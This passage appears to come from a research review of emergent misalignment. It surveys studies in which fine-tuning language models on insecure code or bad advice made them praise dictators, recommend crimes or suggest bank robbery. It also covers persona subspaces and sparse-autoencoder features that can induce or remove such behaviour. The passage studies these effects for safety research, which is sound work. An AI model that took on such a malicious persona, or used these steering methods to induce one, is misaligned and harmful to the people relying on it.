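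Fine-tuning can therefore damage features, even though it preserved useful bird features in the Waterbirds experiments. It is less clear how much fine-tuning damaged features in Kumar and colleagues' networks, because their OOD scores come from readouts fitted to in-distribution examples. A readout fitted to the new kind of picture might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

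Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The resulting models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

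Fine-tuning on bad advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't have this effect.

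The insecure-code result is harder to reproduce in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two open models did so with both random seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Reckless medical advice raised the misalignment scores of all 12 models they trained on it, but some test items concerned harm and safety, which are close to the subject of that training data.

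In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. After training on insecure code, the models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but they gave more discriminatory answers on a broader test. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment.

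### Two explanations

Nadaf describes two explanations of why such narrow training has such broad effects. One is that the examples are evidence about what kind of author wrote them. Suppose the odds of a malicious author are initially 1 to 1,000, and a malicious author is twice as likely as an ordinary one to leave a particular flaw in the code. Ten such flaws multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. If the user requests flawed code for a course, an ordinary author would include the flaws too, so the odds hardly change.

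Gradient descent doesn't calculate these odds, but if the model already has a feature for malicious authors, strengthening it would make the insecure code more probable and so reduce the loss. The stronger feature would also affect answers on other subjects.

The other explanation is that the broad effect is a by-product of optimisation. Training changes whichever weights reduce the loss on insecure code, and some of those weights also affect unrelated answers. On this account, the network need not have connected insecure code with crime before training.

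The timing of the effect doesn't clearly favour either explanation. In the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment after training on insecure code, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. That seems to favour a by-product of continued training, because the first example already provides evidence about the author. But the odds could rise steadily for a long time before the answers changed noticeably, as in the earlier example of a smooth change that looks like a jump.

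Nadaf looked for a connection between insecure code and misaligned answers at the start of training, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with 14 billion parameters. For pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions, Nadaf estimated how much the first training step would raise the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. The estimated increase was larger for insecure code than for the same code with an educational framing in 69% of 75 groups of prompts.

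However, the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. After Nadaf adjusted for step size, a training step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed more in the misaligned direction than a step on insecure code. Most of the early movement is therefore unrelated to bad intent, which fits the by-product explanation better.

### Blocking a subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf's main experiment tested whether fine-tuning depends on something already in the model. It began with the original chat model, before any harmful fine-tuning:

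1. Generate an answer under a neutral prompt.
2. Run exactly the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as careful.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other and average the difference over the answer. The words are identical, so the difference reflects the description of the speaker.
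4. Repeat this with other answers and descriptions, and keep the few directions that account for most of the differences. These directions span the persona subspace.

The persona subspaces from four subjects, including medicine and code, overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would. The subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, which makes that ratio less remarkable. But most of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace, so it captured more than style.

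Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing this subspace from its activations. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, each activation h becomes

h − UUᵀh

Ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking the persona subspace reduced this to 0.0%, while blocking a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, but adding a random direction of the same size produced none.

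So the original model already contained directions that could produce such answers, and fine-tuning seems to have needed them. But the random subspace is a weak control, because a few random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of a model's activity. Blocking them might not interfere with training, regardless of what the model was learning. Nadaf didn't test a subspace that carried as much activity as the persona subspace.

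Blocking the persona subspace also eliminated the behaviour the model was supposed to learn. Its score for giving bad advice on the training subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made the answers better aligned would lower it. The block may have prevented the model from representing any bad character at all, in which case the result shows little about why narrow training affects behaviour on other subjects.

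The model's answers also did not reproduce the difference between insecure and educational code. A judge model rated 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version. The contrast that best supports the author explanation was therefore missing or reversed in the model Nadaf used to test that explanation.

The timing of the block also mattered, since applying it after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment. The finished model may have other ways of producing harmful answers, or the block may work less well at that stage.

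The two explanations also differ on what should happen when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. If the model infers what kind of author wrote the data, bad advice on four subjects should cause more misalignment than bad advice on one, because it is stronger evidence that the author is generally bad. Nadaf found that training on four subjects raised the probability of misaligned answers by more than the combined effect of four separate fine-tunes, but the result reversed when the calculation also included changes in the probability of aligned answers. The judge model rated 26.9% of answers as misaligned after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

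### Where the persona directions come from

Nadaf took the subspace from a model that had already been through chat training, so the subspace could have come from that stage. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) compared copies of OLMo-3 7B saved throughout its pretraining. After 0.22% of pretraining, they could already extract directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Adding these early directions to the finished chat model still made it express the traits more strongly.

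The directions changed a lot during pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. This is far above chance in a space with so many dimensions, but later training could still have added much of the detail. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also didn't test whether harmful fine-tuning uses these directions.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence on that point. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

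This method is much better at finding old structure than new. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text describes every change in terms of the features it found there. If fine-tuning had also created a new feature, the autoencoder might have missed it or split it among several old ones. The experiments that strengthened and weakened the old features show that these features can control the behaviour, but don't rule out that something else also does.

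*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. It reports that fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but that fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written wording seems to matter, so activating the relevant features isn't enough by itself.

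Different harmful datasets also seem to work partly through the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model towards its misaligned state. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, which would almost never happen if the rankings were unrelated.

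They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring five selected heads | After restoring five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This test used only nine questions. It shows that the changes to these heads matter, but it doesn't rule out that three copies of the same model developed the same new function in the same place. All three datasets also consist of advice, so the overlap may be smaller for other kinds of data.

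### Similarity to the training examples

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning does not switch a model to a generally evil character. They ran 822 prompts through each model before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

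The figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model. Still, there was almost no such correlation before fine-tuning. When they told the original models to be evil, the correlation varied widely between models and averaged −0.08. Fine-tuning and acting out an evil character therefore seem to affect different prompts.

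The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues tested several changes of format, including rewriting bad advice as computer code with the same content. Across their tests, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when the data took the form of code instead of advice. This could help explain why insecure code has such weak effects in many models.

The directions associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%. (A low cosine alone would be weak evidence, as the comparison of truth probes showed, but this intervention also changed the model's answers.)

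Domingues and colleagues' results are also evidence against the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a single evil character. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight original questions, 68% differed on at least one of these behaviours by more than 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Different datasets might still strengthen different characters that the model already had.

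None of this shows that fine-tuning creates new structure. Li and colleagues calculated their distances from activations before fine-tuning, so the pattern of harmful answers depends on how the original model represented the prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation between questions in how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

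Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Using 128 directions taken from the changes on training prompts, they could reconstruct the changes on test prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. At a middle layer, test prompts whose activations were more similar to those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed in more similar ways.

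The fine-tuning method may explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small updates that can act along only a limited number of directions. Nadaf, Haseeb and Tahir, and Schreiber and Goldstein also used LoRA. LoRA may make changes look more alike across prompts than they would if every weight could change freely.

### A narrower solution, or lost safety training

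If broad misalignment is only a by-product, a different training schedule might teach the narrow behaviour without it. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of varying the learning rate while training on risky financial advice. With more than 200 test questions, no run that fitted the training data at least as well was more than about 5 points better aligned on a 100-point scale. The training loss largely determined how misaligned the model became.

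A narrow solution may still exist, because the schedules may all have led to the same kind of solution. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than a narrow one. If so, training would tend to find the broad solution even if the model could represent both. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that stopping training early can sometimes avoid the broad solution. In five of their seven cases, a model could learn at least 90% of the insecure-coding task without becoming measurably misaligned.

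Fine-tuning may instead mainly erode earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

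Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, which suggests that the original behaviour was still easy to recover. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Misalignment also seemed to disappear almost at once in its experiments, but this was largely because the answers differed in length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

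### What would settle the question

Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so the results don't yet distinguish between them. A decisive experiment would use one model in which fine-tuning on insecure code clearly causes more misalignment than fine-tuning on the same code requested for a course. It would also need copies of that model saved before chat training, so that researchers could use them to define the persona subspace in advance.

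They would then fine-tune the model with that subspace blocked and, as controls, block other subspaces that account for just as much of its activity. Afterwards they would ask it to write insecure code and to play a villain in a story. If it could do both but no longer gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, the subspace would be responsible for the spread of harmful behavior to those questions. If it could do neither, the block would have removed too much to tell. Repeating the experiment while training all the weights would show whether the result depends on LoRA.

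Researchers could look for new structure by training a sparse autoencoder on activations from both the original and the fine-tuned model. A feature that appeared only after fine-tuning would be good evidence of new structure if removing it stopped the harmful answers and no combination of old features could replace it.

They could also add the old persona directions to the original model, at a strength that makes it give as many harmful answers as the fine-tuned one, and compare the two models question by question. If both went wrong on the same questions, mostly ones close to the training data, stronger use of the old directions would be enough to explain the change. If the original model's harmful answers were instead spread evenly over all kinds of question, fine-tuning must also have changed when the model uses those directions.
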